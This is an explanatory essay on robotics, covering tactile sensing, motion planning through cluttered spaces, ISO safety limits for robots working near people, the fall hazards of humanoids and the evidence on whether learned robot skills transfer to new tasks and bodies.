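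It would also avoid the risk of depending on touch. When Li's team removed the touch signal from their own policy, which made the best use of its sensor, its score at lifting the can fell from 88% to zero. *FELT* (2026) found a milder effect on four real tasks. Robots averaged 62.5% with touch and 45% if they had trained with cameras only. A policy that had trained with touch but then received only zeros in place of touch readings averaged 36%, so a robot with a broken sensor may be worse off than one that never had it. This is a particular problem for sensors that wear out, and even replacing them can cause trouble. Yang and colleagues found that readings from their cheap pads shifted when they fitted new ones.

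Companies are taking different approaches. Physical Intelligence has relied on cameras near the fingers and on more demonstrations. Brooks criticised Figure in 2025 for learning from video alone, but the company now uses touch sensors and palm cameras on its humanoid.

Both could be right, for different jobs. A plug going into a socket is at least partly visible, so with more training, robots using cameras might do this as well as robots with touch sensing. A camera can't see an object's weight, but a robot can slowly lift the object a little, watch for slipping and tighten its grip. These workarounds help little when the robot's own hand blocks the view or the object breaks on the first slip. Cooks face similar problems when they feel for a jar behind a row of bottles or pick up a raw egg with wet fingers.

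## Working in tight and cluttered spaces

To get a jar from behind a row of bottles, a robot has to cross the kitchen and then work its arm between the shelves without knocking anything over. Companies already sell robots that can navigate many kinds of building, but nearly all the robots that can reach into a crowded space are still in laboratories.

### Moving through a building

WHILL's self-driving wheelchairs take passengers between floors at Narita Airport in Japan, and Aethon's T3 robots travel around multi-storey hospitals. Amazon's Proteus moves loads of up to 400 kg through warehouses, and a drone called Elios 3 inspects the insides of boilers and mine shafts. Rivière and Denain attribute this success to the large margin for error in navigation. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it grasps a glass. A robot that is only navigating also has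 no contact forces to manage, and what it learns in simulation transfers well to real buildings.

The buildings also make the job easier. Most of these robots work in places that someone has already mapped, and the Narita wheelchairs communicate with the elevators electronically, so they don't have to press buttons. Research robots that operated the elevator themselves took at least five times as long as a person.

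### Stairs and doors

Newman points out that wheeled robots can't climb stairs, step over clutter or lean into a cupboard. Humanoids should be able to do all three, but speakers at a conference covered by Fortune (2025) warned that many robots that can do a backflip still struggle with stairs. When Quanta Magazine asked in March 2026 whether Agility's Digit and Boston Dynamics' Atlas could handle any staircase or doorway, Jonathan Hurst answered "Not reliably" and Scott Kuindersma didn't think the problem was "totally solved".

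Either robot could probably manage a particular door, but managing any door is harder because doors differ in weight, handle and direction of swing, and a robot can't see how hard a door will resist. Quanta attributed much of the difficulty to poor force control. A door handle can move only along an arc around the hinges. If a robot holds the handle with a stiffness of 5,000 newtons per metre and pulls along an arc that is wrong by a centimetre, it strains against the hinges with 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5-kilogram bag of flour. A more compliant arm would give way and follow the handle's actual path.

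A hospital can install automatic doors and move its robots between floors by elevator. Few people would install automatic doors at home, and a robot there would still have to climb any stairs.

### Configuration space

Seven angles describe the posture of an arm with seven joints, so engineers treat the posture as a single point in a seven-dimensional space called configuration space. *Toward Generalist Neural Motion Planners for Robotic Manipulators* (Soleymanzadeh, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) explains that this lets a program plan the motion of a point instead of a bulky limb. Each obstacle removes from the space every posture in which part of the arm would hit it. The program then has to find a path from the starting point to the goal through the space that remains.

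The configuration space of an arm with only a shoulder and an elbow can be drawn as a two-dimensional plot, with one joint angle on each axis. A thin post beside the arm takes up a large curved region of the plot, because many combinations of the two angles make the upper arm or the forearm hit the post. A room can therefore look fairly empty even though most of the useful postures would cause a collision, as an example in *Bayesian Local Sampling-based Planning* (2019) shows.

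A program can't check every posture, because seven joints with 100 steps each allow 100 trillion of them. The best exact methods take time that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, according to *Analysis of Obstacle based Probabilistic RoadMap Method using Geometric Probability* (2019). Most planners instead pick postures at random, discard those that would cause a collision, and link neighbouring postures until a chain connects the start to the goal.

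### The narrow-passage problem

Random sampling works badly when the only route runs through a small part of the space. Suppose that an arm fits between two bottles only if each of its seven joints is within a particular tenth of its range. The chance that a random posture fits is

p = (1/10)⁷ = 1 in 10 million

The chance of finding at least one posture that fits after N random tries is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is 63% after 10 million tries and 95% after 30 million. A planner that checks 100,000 postures a second would take 100 seconds to try 10 million. If the bottles were closer together and each joint had only half as much freedom, p would fall by a factor of 2⁷, or 128, and reaching a 63% chance would take more than three and a half hours. The planner also needs several fitting postures close together to build a path through the gap.

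Real gaps seldom restrict every joint this tightly. If only four joints each had to be within a tenth of their range, one posture in 10,000 would fit. Planners can also sample more efficiently. The popular planner RRTConnect grows one tree of postures from the start and another from the goal, so if the goal is inside a cupboard, the second tree starts there. The planner in *Selective Densification for Rapid Motion Planning in High Dimensions with Narrow Passages* (2025) samples coarsely in the open and more densely in narrow places.

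Even so, planning movements in tight spaces takes time. *MoMa-NMP* (Kan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the motion planner RRTConnect on 1,000 problems in simulated rooms with tables, drawers, shelves and pillars. The planner solved 9% of them with 3 seconds per problem and 81% with a minute per problem.

### What a real kitchen adds

Those simulated problems came with a perfect description of the room. In a real kitchen, the robot's cameras can't see what is behind the front row of bottles, and the arm blocks part of the view when it reaches in.

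People also move while the robot is planning. In the main simulated test, RRTConnect took 12.5 seconds on average when it succeeded, long enough for a person to walk about 17 metres at a normal pace. A plan that was safe at the start could send the arm into a cook who has since stepped up to the counter.

The arm may also be too thick. If the wrist is wider than the gap, no amount of computing or training will get it through.

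Planners like RRTConnect treat all contact as failure, but people reaching into a fridge touch things constantly, nudging a bottle aside with a knuckle or resting a forearm on the shelf. Some jobs require contact. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory robot that inserts cables into motors and solders them. Sometimes a cable gets stuck, and the camera images aren't sharp enough to show it. A force sensor under the motor detects the extra load, and the robot pulls the cable back 2.5 to 4 millimetres and tries again.

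### Planners that learn

Engineers can train a network to turn sensor readings directly into a safe movement, so the robot doesn't have to search for a path each time. Soleymanzadeh and colleagues are cautious about this because a small change in a room can greatly change the configuration space. If someone moves a bottle by two centimetres, the best route may be blocked and the robot may need to move in a completely different way. Networks tend to produce similar outputs for similar inputs, so they often perform badly in rooms unlike those in their training data.

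Kan's team at Carnegie Mellon University tried to overcome this with a lot of varied practice. Their robot is a seven-joint arm on a wheeled base that can slide in two directions and turn, which makes ten dimensions of movement. They generated simulated rooms and used a conventional planner called cuRobo to find routes through them. They let cuRobo plan routes that passed within 4 millimetres of obstacles and moved the base unrealistically fast, because otherwise it often found no route. A second program then adjusted each movement to keep the robot further from obstacles.

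The network learned to copy about 6.7 million of these routes, which gave it a success rate of 64.8% in simulation. It then practised in simulated rooms while a program that knew the exact position of every obstacle corrected it, and this raised the rate to 87.0%. The team compared it with conventional planners, and then ran all three on a real robot in ten unfamiliar rooms:

| Planner | Success in simulation | Success in real rooms |
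|---|---|---|
| Learned planner | 87.0% | 77.5% |
| RRTConnect | 85.3% | 21.3% |
| cuRobo | 46.9% | 28.8% |

The conventional planners had big advantages in simulation, including perfect knowledge of the room and eight suitable final postures to choose from. In the real rooms they planned only once, using the first view from the robot's sensors. The learned planner made a new plan 12 times a second, so a person walking past would move only about 12 centimetres between plans. The way the team used RRTConnect therefore explains some of its sharp drop in performance. But RRTConnect was too slow to replan often, and replanning caused more collisions, because the software that removed the robot's own body from the picture also removed nearby obstacles.

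All 18 of the learned planner's failures in the real rooms were collisions. Some were with objects the sensors could barely detect, and others were with chairs, which the training rooms didn't contain. A network can partly learn to handle incomplete views. In a separate set of 44 trials, a version trained on realistic, partly blocked views succeeded 79.5% of the time, compared with 54.5% for one trained on complete views.

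This is good evidence about avoiding obstacles, but the robot never had to pick anything up. Its hand stayed in one fixed pose, and the robot succeeded if it reached the right spot without touching anything.

Another learned planner collided more often in confined spaces. In *PerFACT* (2025), a real arm reached its target in all 50 trials in each of three settings, but it avoided collisions in 96% of trials on table tops, 60% around furniture with moving parts and 36% in shelves. The arm relied on one or two cameras with partial, noisy views.

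Clutter also makes it harder to find the right object. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) reports that robot policies succeeded less often as the number of objects near the target increased, almost entirely because they reached for the wrong object. A system with a separate planning module did nearly twice as well as the best general policy, but it also did much worse in clutter. A better path planner would not stop a robot from reaching for the wrong object, but marking targets with coloured boxes, as Wu's team did, might help.

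### Cables in a PC case and on a battery

Rivière and Denain chose a demanding test of work in a confined space, in which a robot must connect at least three types of cable inside an ordinary desktop computer with its other parts already in place. The computer must then start and run normally. By February 2026, no robot had attempted the whole task, although robots had plugged cables into a computer's easily accessible front panel. One system had inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, at 27 seconds each.

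The battery maker CATL, by contrast, already has humanoids connecting cables at its factory in Luoyang, China. They succeed more than 99% of the time and work about as fast as experienced employees, according to Gasgoo's *CATL brings humanoid robots onto battery lines in scale manufacturing*. This is impressive because the cables can twist and sag. But Yicai's *China's CATL Deploys Embodied Intelligent Robots at Luoyang Battery Plant* reports that the robots attach test plugs to set positions on finished battery packs, and Rivière and Denain consider these connectors much easier to reach than the inside of a PC. CATL's result is therefore strong evidence that robots can handle flexible cables reliably, but weak evidence that they can do it in a cramped space.

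Nvidia and the manufacturer Foxconn have tried using robots to connect four cables to a circuit board in a server tray. ServerNews' *Машины, которые делают машины* (2026) reports a success rate of 90–95% and an average of 40 seconds per cable. At that speed, connecting all four takes 160 seconds, while the target is 72. If the success rate is also per cable, the robots connect all four without a failure only 66–81% of the time. To achieve these results, the companies had to make special 3D-printed fingertips, add force sensors and train a vision model to locate tiny connectors among reflections, according to World Journal's *Nvidia攜鴻海攻AI 機器人幫大忙 伺服器產線自動化首曝光*.

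Packed data-centre racks are even harder to work in, with less than a millimetre between some cables. *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test board built to imitate one. A robot had to unplug a cable, clean its tip and plug it back in. It scored 76% with two cameras and 36% with a single camera on its wrist. But the score averages grasping and inserting, and the figures imply that the two-camera version finished the whole job in only 54% to 65% of trials.

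He and his colleagues also left every other port empty because the robot's two-fingered gripper couldn't work cleanly among tightly packed connectors. They have designed another board with car wiring in an enclosed, partly hidden space, but have not yet published results for it.

Building a special machine doesn't guarantee success either. *Automated Terminal-to-Housing Assembly System for Flat Ribbon Cable Harness* (Choi, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that can only fit ribbon cables into connectors, using guides and clamps instead of cameras. It succeeded in 83.75% of 80 trials.

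### Planning, limb size or data

Path search is probably not the main obstacle. RRTConnect solved 85% of Kan's simulated problems when given the location of everything and up to a minute to search. That rate somewhat overstates its ability, because all of those problems had a known solution. But faster computers can shorten the search, and the learned planner already avoids most of the wait.

Limb size also affects how hard the planning is. A wrist 10 centimetres wide has 1 centimetre to spare in an 11-centimetre gap, and a 9-centimetre wrist has 2. If that doubled the freedom of all seven joints, a random posture would be 128 times as likely to fit. Slimming the wrist by a centimetre could therefore save more planning time than using a computer 100 times as fast. Nvidia's printed fingertips suggest that slimming the fingers, at least, is partly ordinary engineering. Slimming the whole wrist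 without weakening it is harder, for the same reasons that strong, small robot hands are difficult to build.

How hard it is to get training data depends on whether the robot is allowed to touch things. Kan's team produced about 465 routes an hour on each graphics processor, so 6.7 million took roughly 14,400 processor-hours, or six days on 100 processors. Adding chairs to the simulated rooms would take little extra work. Avoiding obstacles therefore looks like a scaling problem, and robots should keep getting better at it without a breakthrough.

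Simulators are worse at modelling bending cables and surfaces that rub together, so people have to record most of the examples for a task like plugging in a cable at the bottom of a PC case. The robot that He and colleagues tested needed only about 100 demonstrations for each stage of its job, but it failed when someone removed a red block from the background and again when a cable on its own arm hung differently. The team got around both problems by cropping the images and tidying the cable, which would be difficult inside a crowded case. Recordings from many different PC cases would probably help more.

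Tedrake's check is to have a person wire up the PC using the robot's own arm and cameras, which would show how much of the problem is hardware. If the operator couldn't see the socket or fit the gripper around the plug, engineers would have to start with smaller fingers and a camera between them. He and colleagues found that force readings helped only while the robot was inserting the plug, which is also when the view is worst. An operator who could see and reach the socket but still couldn't seat the plug might therefore need a better sense of touch.

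## Working safely near people

The kitchen argument requires a robot cook to work within arm's length of colleagues without hurting them. Robot arms bolted to factory floors already do this. The main rules are in ISO 10218, the international standard for industrial robots. The current edition of its first part, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), was published in February of that year. Many of the numerical values come from a 2016 companion document, ISO/TS 15066. According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, the revised standard adopted that document's contact limits unchanged.

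The rules allow a person near a moving arm mainly if the arm stops before the person reaches it or moves gently enough that a collision doesn't hurt.

### Keeping a distance

The first method sets a minimum distance between person and robot:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_p is the closest a person may come while the robot is moving. S_h is how far the person can walk before the robot has stopped. S_r is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. C is how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before a sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

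Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, calculated the required separation for a KUKA arm moving at 1 metre per second. The arm took 0.1 seconds to react and 0.43 seconds to stop. The standard assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres per second, so a person could cover 0.85 metres in that time (S_h). The arm itself would travel 0.10 metres while reacting (S_r) and 0.22 metres while stopping (S_s), and the other terms were close to zero. The total was 1.17 metres, which is too far apart for two cooks working at one counter.

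The distance grows quickly with speed. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) uses a version of the formula in which the braking distance is v²/2a, where v is the robot's speed and a its deceleration. If the KUKA arm moved twice as fast and braked equally hard, it would need about 2.6 metres.

Wear can also increase the distance a robot must keep from people. In an example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a robot reacts 0.06 seconds later than it used to, its brakes weaken, and the uncertainty in its sensor readings grows by 10 centimetres. The required distance rises from 1.90 to 2.86 metres, mostly because of the weaker brakes.

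### Limiting the force of contact

The second method allows contact but limits the robot's speed. When a moving arm hits something, the force peaks at about v√(mk), as described earlier. A person's body can also move away, so the standard replaces the arm's mass m with a smaller combined mass, μ. Keeping the force below a permitted maximum gives the speed limit:

v ≤ F_max/√(kμ), where μ = 1/(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

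Here v is the speed at which the robot and person approach each other, F_max is the largest permitted force, and k is the stiffness of the body part. The robot's effective mass, m_R, is half the mass of its moving parts plus the mass of whatever it is carrying. The effective mass of the body part is m_H, and μ combines the two masses.

The limits on force and pressure come largely from a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. The limits therefore mark the start of pain, well short of injury. They usually allow a knock lasting less than half a second to be twice as hard as a sustained push. For the back of the hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives limits of 280 newtons for the first half-second and 140 after that.

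Svarny's team calculated the limit for their KUKA arm hitting someone in the chest. The arm's moving parts weigh 23.9 kilograms, so m_R is about 12. For the chest, m_H is 40 kilograms and k is 25,000 newtons per metre. The pressure limit is 240 newtons per square centimetre, and the team assumed contact over one square centimetre, so F_max is 240 newtons. That makes μ 9.2 kilograms and the speed limit

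240/√(25,000 × 9.2) = 0.50 metres per second

The arm can otherwise move at 1 metre per second, so allowing contact halves its speed. Combining both methods gave the best performance. The arm ran at full speed until someone came within 1.33 metres, then slowed to 0.42 metres per second, and stopped only if the person's head came within 0.60 metres.

The limit depends on the body part. For a lighter arm, Zanella and colleagues calculated average limits of 2.2 metres per second for a hand, 1.5 for the chest and only 0.22 for the face. A robot that can't detect which part it might hit has to keep to the limit for the face. If it might also trap the person against something, and its engineers use the standard's simple estimate of its mass, the limit falls to 0.10 metres per second. At that speed, reaching 60 centimetres across a counter would take six seconds.

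*3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2020) gives similar limits of 0.13 and 0.16 metres per second for two common arms that might trap a hand against a table. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the final draft of the revised standard also offered the simpler option of treating any contact below 0.25 metres per second as safe. That threshold is higher than several of these calculated limits.

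Tools make contact more dangerous, because the permitted force shrinks with the area of contact. If the KUKA arm held a knife whose tip touched the chest over one square millimetre, F_max would be 2.4 newtons and the speed limit 5 millimetres per second. The formula describes blunt contact, so it isn't suitable for approving a knife, but it shows why a gentle arm isn't enough. The 2025 revision likewise no longer treats a robot as "collaborative" in itself, so engineers have to assess the whole job, including the tool.

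### Why a walking robot fits neither method

Both methods rely on the robot having a safe way to stop. A safety system can stop a fixed arm by cutting the power and applying the brakes. A walking robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall.

Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this the fail-passive gap. The Siemens engineers put a Unitree G1 humanoid in a small work area with a light curtain, a set of beams that detects anyone stepping through. When someone broke a beam, a safety computer sent the robot a command to stop and stand still. The robot took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. If the command arrived while one foot was in the air, the robot had to finish the step first, and stopping too abruptly could have made it fall.

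The worst case was about 1.1 seconds, including delays in the sensors and the wireless link. A person could walk 1.8 metres in that time, and a humanoid walking towards them at 1 metre per second could cover up to another 1.1 metres. The required distance would therefore be about 2.9 metres.

Limiting contact doesn't help much either. If an 80-kilogram humanoid walked into someone's chest and its whole mass counted, the formula would limit it to 0.29 metres per second, less than a fifth of the walking speed that the standard assumes for people. At that speed it would carry about 3.5 joules of energy. If it toppled from standing, with its centre of mass 90 centimetres up, it would release about 700 joules, 200 times what the contact rule allows, though only part of that would go into a person underneath.

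### Brooks's three metres

Brooks tells people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size walking robot, which happens to match the estimate above. He says that when the robot starts to lose its balance, its motors put a lot of energy into the legs to restore it. If the robot falls anyway, the legs swing freely and hit whatever is in the way. One reader suggested cutting power to the motors as soon as the robot detects a fall. Brooks replied that the limbs would be "like an axe falling on you" because they would already be moving fast.

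Brooks also warns against judging full-size robots by the small ones in videos. Doubling every length multiplies a robot's volume, and so its mass, by 2³, or 8. He concludes that the larger robot needs eight times the energy, and perhaps more because its legs would have to be proportionally thicker.

Doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies the energy released in a fall by 16, not 8. That energy is mass times gravity times the height of the centre of mass, and doubling the dimensions makes the mass eight times as large and the height twice as large. A robot 90 centimetres tall weighing 10 kilograms would release about 44 joules, and a copy with twice the dimensions would release about 700. A factor of 8 is right only if the limbs of both robots move at the same speed. Brooks assumes the same acceleration, which over twice the distance also gives a factor of 16.

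Real robots are not scale copies of one another, however. The G1, one of the smaller humanoids, already weighs 35 kilograms, and Neura's 4NE1 weighs 80. Even if the 4NE1 were twice as tall as the G1, its fall would release less than five times as much energy. The gap is smaller than Brooks suggests, but only because the small robot is heavier than his argument implies.

### A standard for robots that balance

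Existing standards leave a gap for these machines. When the new project was proposed, BSI, Britain's standards body, explained that the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that have to balance, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover industrial use.

A committee is writing ISO 25785-1 to fill that gap. Carole Franklin of the trade association A3 told ZDNet Korea in *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) that the project was approved in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries. She said the standard should be published around May 2028. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the project was at an early stage in mid-2026, with the committee reviewing a draft.

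The draft applies only to workplaces that keep the public out or restrict their access. A restaurant kitchen might qualify, but a home would not. The draft also covers only the robot itself. A separate second part will cover how to install such robots safely for a particular job.

Until then, companies can certify only some of the equipment around a humanoid. Ding and colleagues conclude that no industrial humanoid can yet be certified from end to end. Engineers can certify the light curtain, the emergency button and the computer that sends the stop command, because their parts have known failure rates. In a conventional machine, the last part of the emergency-stop system is a pair of heavy-duty switches that cut the power. Siemens calculates that such a system fails dangerously about once in 136 million hours.

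A humanoid's safety ultimately depends on the software that keeps it upright, and nobody has established a failure rate for that software. Ding's team cut the robot's communications 12 times, and each time it came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 successes are compatible with a true failure rate above 20%.

### Agility's reply

A commenter speaking for Agility Robotics replied under Brooks's essay that regulators already accept robots that work inside a fenced area, so humanoids can start there. The commenter said Agility would then develop a robot that could work safely outside the fence, among people in industrial settings, and called 24 months "a conservative timeline". Brooks replied that all future timelines are conservative until they are not.

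Agility has until autumn 2027 if the timeline starts with the essay's publication in September 2025. According to the reply, though, the timeline "remains" conservative, so it may have started earlier. If it started with Agility's January 2025 safety video, it is almost over.

In late summer 2026, Understanding AI reported that Agility still kept its working humanoids in enclosures. The company planned to use robots outside enclosures "soon", with models that slow or stop when someone gets too close. Agility hasn't missed the later deadline, but meeting the deadline would require doing this before the new standard comes out.

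Fences also give Agility time to find faults like one that its technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, described to Understanding AI. A few robots began to fall over when they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had been flexing, and crouching eventually disconnected a cable. When a robot stood up, the cable slipped back and the leg worked. A short safety test would have missed the fault because it appeared only after thousands of steps.

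### Injuries so far

Humanoid makers know of no one their robots have killed or seriously hurt, according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. There have been several minor incidents. Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026) reported that a Unitree G1 dancing in China turned towards the front row and hit a child in the face with an outstretched arm. Another Unitree robot kicked its operator in the groin.

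In September, Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) described a humanoid that kicked its developer during a demonstration in China without injuring him. In a Russian electronics shop, a humanoid kicked out at a customer who had pushed it. Adevărul noted that the robot might have been following a program or a remote operator.

Even well-understood machines can hurt people when workers bypass safeguards. The worst injury in Infobae's list involved an ordinary industrial robot. At Tesla's factory in Texas, a machine for moving aluminium parts pinned an engineer and dug its metal claws into his back and arm. Someone had forgotten to switch it off while he was working on the software, and a colleague had to press the emergency stop.

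The lack of serious injuries is hard to interpret without knowing how long humanoids have spent near people. China made more than 40,000 of them in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). If each had spent 100 hours near people, the total would be 4 million hours, enough to suggest that serious injuries are rare. But many of these robots perform on stage or work in laboratories, and the makers' knowledge of injuries does not come from a systematic count. The child's injury happened at a performance, where the audience was supposed to be out of reach.

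### What learned policies add

A conventional factory robot repeats movements that an engineer can inspect in advance. A robot running a learned policy chooses its movements based on what its cameras show. It can therefore recover in ways no one programmed when a part slips or a bag falls over, but nobody can list everything it might do.

Generalist wrote in April 2026 that its new model, GEN-1, had learned to shake a bag to settle its contents and reach for falling objects without specific training in either. The company called such behaviour a strength but "also at times a liability", because physical actions have real consequences. A robot that lunges for a falling jar could hit a cook who is also reaching for it.

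Engineers can put a separate program, called a safety filter, between the policy and the motors. Zanella and colleagues describe filters that change the policy's command as little as possible while keeping the robot within a speed or energy limit. The filter only has to slow the arm when someone is near, whatever the arm is reaching for, and engineers can analyse it without understanding the whole neural network.

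This works best for fixed arms and stable bases, because slowing down rarely makes them less safe. With a walking robot, the filter must also avoid causing a fall. Ding and colleagues mention a learned monitor that predicts whether a humanoid can still stop safely and steps in while it can. But the monitor gives a probability, which certifiers cannot currently accept as evidence.

Speed and force limits also do not prevent some accidents. A robot could pour boiling soup over someone's hand while moving slowly and touching nobody. To prevent this, the robot's control policy has to recognize what the robot is carrying and where people are, so safety in such cases depends on the same abilities as the job itself.

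### How many hours would prove it?

If engineers can't list what a robot will do, they can run it for a long time and count injuries. Suppose injuries happen independently at an average rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

To be 95% confident that the true rate is below λ, a company needs this chance to be at most 5%, so T must be about 3/λ. The table is for a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year.

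| Injury rate to rule out | Injury-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 8 weeks |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 1.5 years |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 150 years |

A single injury would raise the required hours by more than half, to about 4.7/λ. The robot also has to accumulate those hours in conditions similar to the intended work, because a year of operation behind a fence provides little evidence of how people will behave beside it. If the company retrains the policy every month, the earlier hours count fully only if the new version is at least as safe.

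The acceptable injury rate depends partly on the number of robots. At one injury per million hours, a restaurant with one robot would expect an injury every 500 years, which may sound acceptable. At the same rate, 100,000 robots, roughly China's expected output of humanoids for 2026, would cause 200 injuries a year.

Companies can learn faster by counting events that are more common than injuries, such as falls, late stops and unexpected lunges. They can record these with fenced robots, without endangering anyone. If each robot falls once every 1,000 hours, a company running 1,000 of them can tell within days whether a repair has helped. Estimating injuries from falls still requires assumptions about how often someone would have been standing where the robot fell.

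Self-driving cars give some reason to think this approach can work for a system that learns. According to Understanding AI, Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers in the places where they operate. Getting there took Waymo many years, and for much of the early testing a person sat in the driver's seat, a safeguard with no obvious equivalent for a humanoid carrying a pan.

### Lighter limbs, soft covers, wheels and faster detection

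Halving the moving mass of Svarny's KUKA arm would raise its speed limit for hitting a chest only from 0.50 to 0.67 metres per second. The gain would be smaller for a hand, which is so light that it moves out of the way. A lighter arm also usually lifts less. Limbs that give way when pushed, discussed earlier, reduce the mass a person feels in a collision without necessarily making the robot weaker.

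Soft covers spread the force over a larger area, and doubling the area doubles the permitted speed until the separate limit on total force applies. They also compress, so a cover as soft as the chest would halve the combined stiffness and raise the speed limit by about 40%. But a cover can't go on a knife, and it can't do much about a falling humanoid. Absorbing 700 joules within 10 centimetres of padding takes an average force of 7,000 newtons, 25 times the limit for brief contact with the back of a hand.

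A wheeled base is a more direct way to prevent falls, because the robot stays upright without power. A safety system can therefore simply switch it off. The startup Dexmate puts the battery and electronics in the base to lower the robot's center of gravity, and its co-founder told Mint that the robot "will not fall". Wheels are also cheaper than legs. The robot can't climb stairs, but most restaurant kitchens have flat floors, so a robot cook could manage without legs.

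Faster detection shortens the required distance, but only up to a point. Svarny's arm needed 1.17 metres, and would still have needed 0.90 if it had reacted instantly, because braking took up most of the time. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of just 24 centimetres for an arm that moves at up to 5 metres per second and reacts in 4 milliseconds. That figure leaves out uncertainty about the person's position and assumes the arm stops within 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. An arm that braked evenly over that time would travel 25 centimetres, so the required distance would be about 44 centimetres.

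Better detection could help more under the contact rule. Zanella and colleagues estimate that a robot could move more than ten times as fast if it could identify which body part it might hit, confirm that it couldn't trap the person, and calculate its own effective mass accurately. Cameras and software that track people's limbs already exist, but in 2019 Svarny's team could not use them in a certified system because no one had approved them for safety. Zanella's team finds that most industrial sites still don't use them.

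Lighter limbs, covers and wheels are ordinary engineering. Reliable detection needs better engineering and a great deal of testing, but none of the four measures is a breakthrough. Together they could let a wheeled robot share a kitchen with people, though it would have to slow down whenever someone came close and might still have to keep its knives and hot pans behind a barrier.

Building a full-size walking robot that can lose power beside someone without hurting them is more likely to need a breakthrough. Brooks thinks it will take a new kind of walking machine. Companies are trying less drastic solutions first. Neura's founder told Mint that if the 4NE1 can't recover its balance, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building, which should keep it from toppling sideways onto people. 1X has made its home humanoid light and yielding but is still excluding families with young children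 from its first tests.

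## Whether laboratory results carry over to new places and long shifts

Physical Intelligence needed about eight hours of recordings to teach a robot to turn a sock inside out. If a household has 200 chores and each takes that long to teach, somebody would have to record 1,600 hours of demonstrations, most of a working year, before the robot could do them all. A new pan or a different duvet might then require more recordings.

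A factory can train a robot to do a single task or buy a machine built for it, and Rivière and Denain expect the purpose-built machine to perform better. A robot that learns is useful mainly when it can switch to new products, rooms or jobs without much retraining.

The two camps disagree more about whether skills carry over than about cloth, touch or any other single skill. If skills do carry over, each recording helps with many jobs, and a company can spread the cost of a huge dataset across all of them. Otherwise, every job needs its own dataset. A sceptic can accept all the laboratory successes so far and still doubt that robots will do much outside the laboratory.

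In February 2026 Rivière and Denain found that companies rarely showed that their robots' skills transferred to new situations. When Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a door, it oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably trained on that particular lock. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot to lace a shoe with 70% success. In a messier version of the task, the success rate was only 40%, even with 3,000 demonstrations.

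Laundry and tidying were the exceptions. One Physical Intelligence model, trained on data from about 104 homes, tidied unfamiliar homes nearly as well as a model that had trained in them. There was also some earlier evidence that skills transfer between robot bodies. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a humanoid and a different pair of arms could do tasks it had taught only to a two-armed research robot.

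### π0.7: new tasks and a new body

The best evidence of transfer so far came from Physical Intelligence's π0.7, two months after that review. The company wanted to train on all its data, including clumsy demonstrations, failed attempts and recordings of robots running its older models.

To keep the robot from imitating the bad recordings, Ai and colleagues labelled every recording with its length, any mistakes and the quality score described earlier. In training they randomly left some labels out so that the model could work with or without them. When the robot is in use, the operator also asks for no mistakes and a completion time that only about 15% of the recordings beat.

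To check whether the labels helped, the team ranked its recordings of T-shirt and shorts folding by quality and speed. It then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on the full set, with and without labels. With labels, the robot kept improving as the data grew, even though the average recording got worse, but adding the poorer recordings without labels could make the robot worse. The result is encouraging for anyone relying on scale, because poor recordings are plentiful and easy to collect.

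Task variety also mattered, since removing the fifth of the data with the most varied tasks hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks much more than removing a random fifth did.

The same π0.7 model matched specialist versions that the company had trained separately to make espresso, fold laundry and build boxes, and it was faster than they were at laundry and boxes. The result is less surprising because π0.7's training data included recordings of those specialists, but it means a customer could use one model for all three jobs. Rivière and Denain describe a similar result from the Toyota Research Institute, where a pretrained model, after fine-tuning, matched or beat single-task models on nearly every task in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials.

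One test used a pair of heavy industrial UR5e arms, which the company had recorded doing other jobs but never folding laundry. Most of its folding data came from a smaller, lighter robot, whose operators tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. On the UR5e arms, π0.7 instead brought the gripper straight down on the cloth, which suited the arms' size and position better. It folded shirts successfully 80% of the time.

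For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators tried to fold shirts by steering the same arms. They averaged 375 hours of teleoperation experience but had never folded a shirt with this robot. Each had three attempts and no practice, and together they succeeded 80.6% of the time.

The near tie is weaker evidence than it looks. The operators made about 30 attempts, so their true success rate could be anywhere from roughly 61% to 92%. They also completed more of the job on average, 90.9% compared with the policy's 85.6%, and would probably have improved after a day's practice. Every shirt started flat on the table, so neither the operators nor the policy had to untangle one first.

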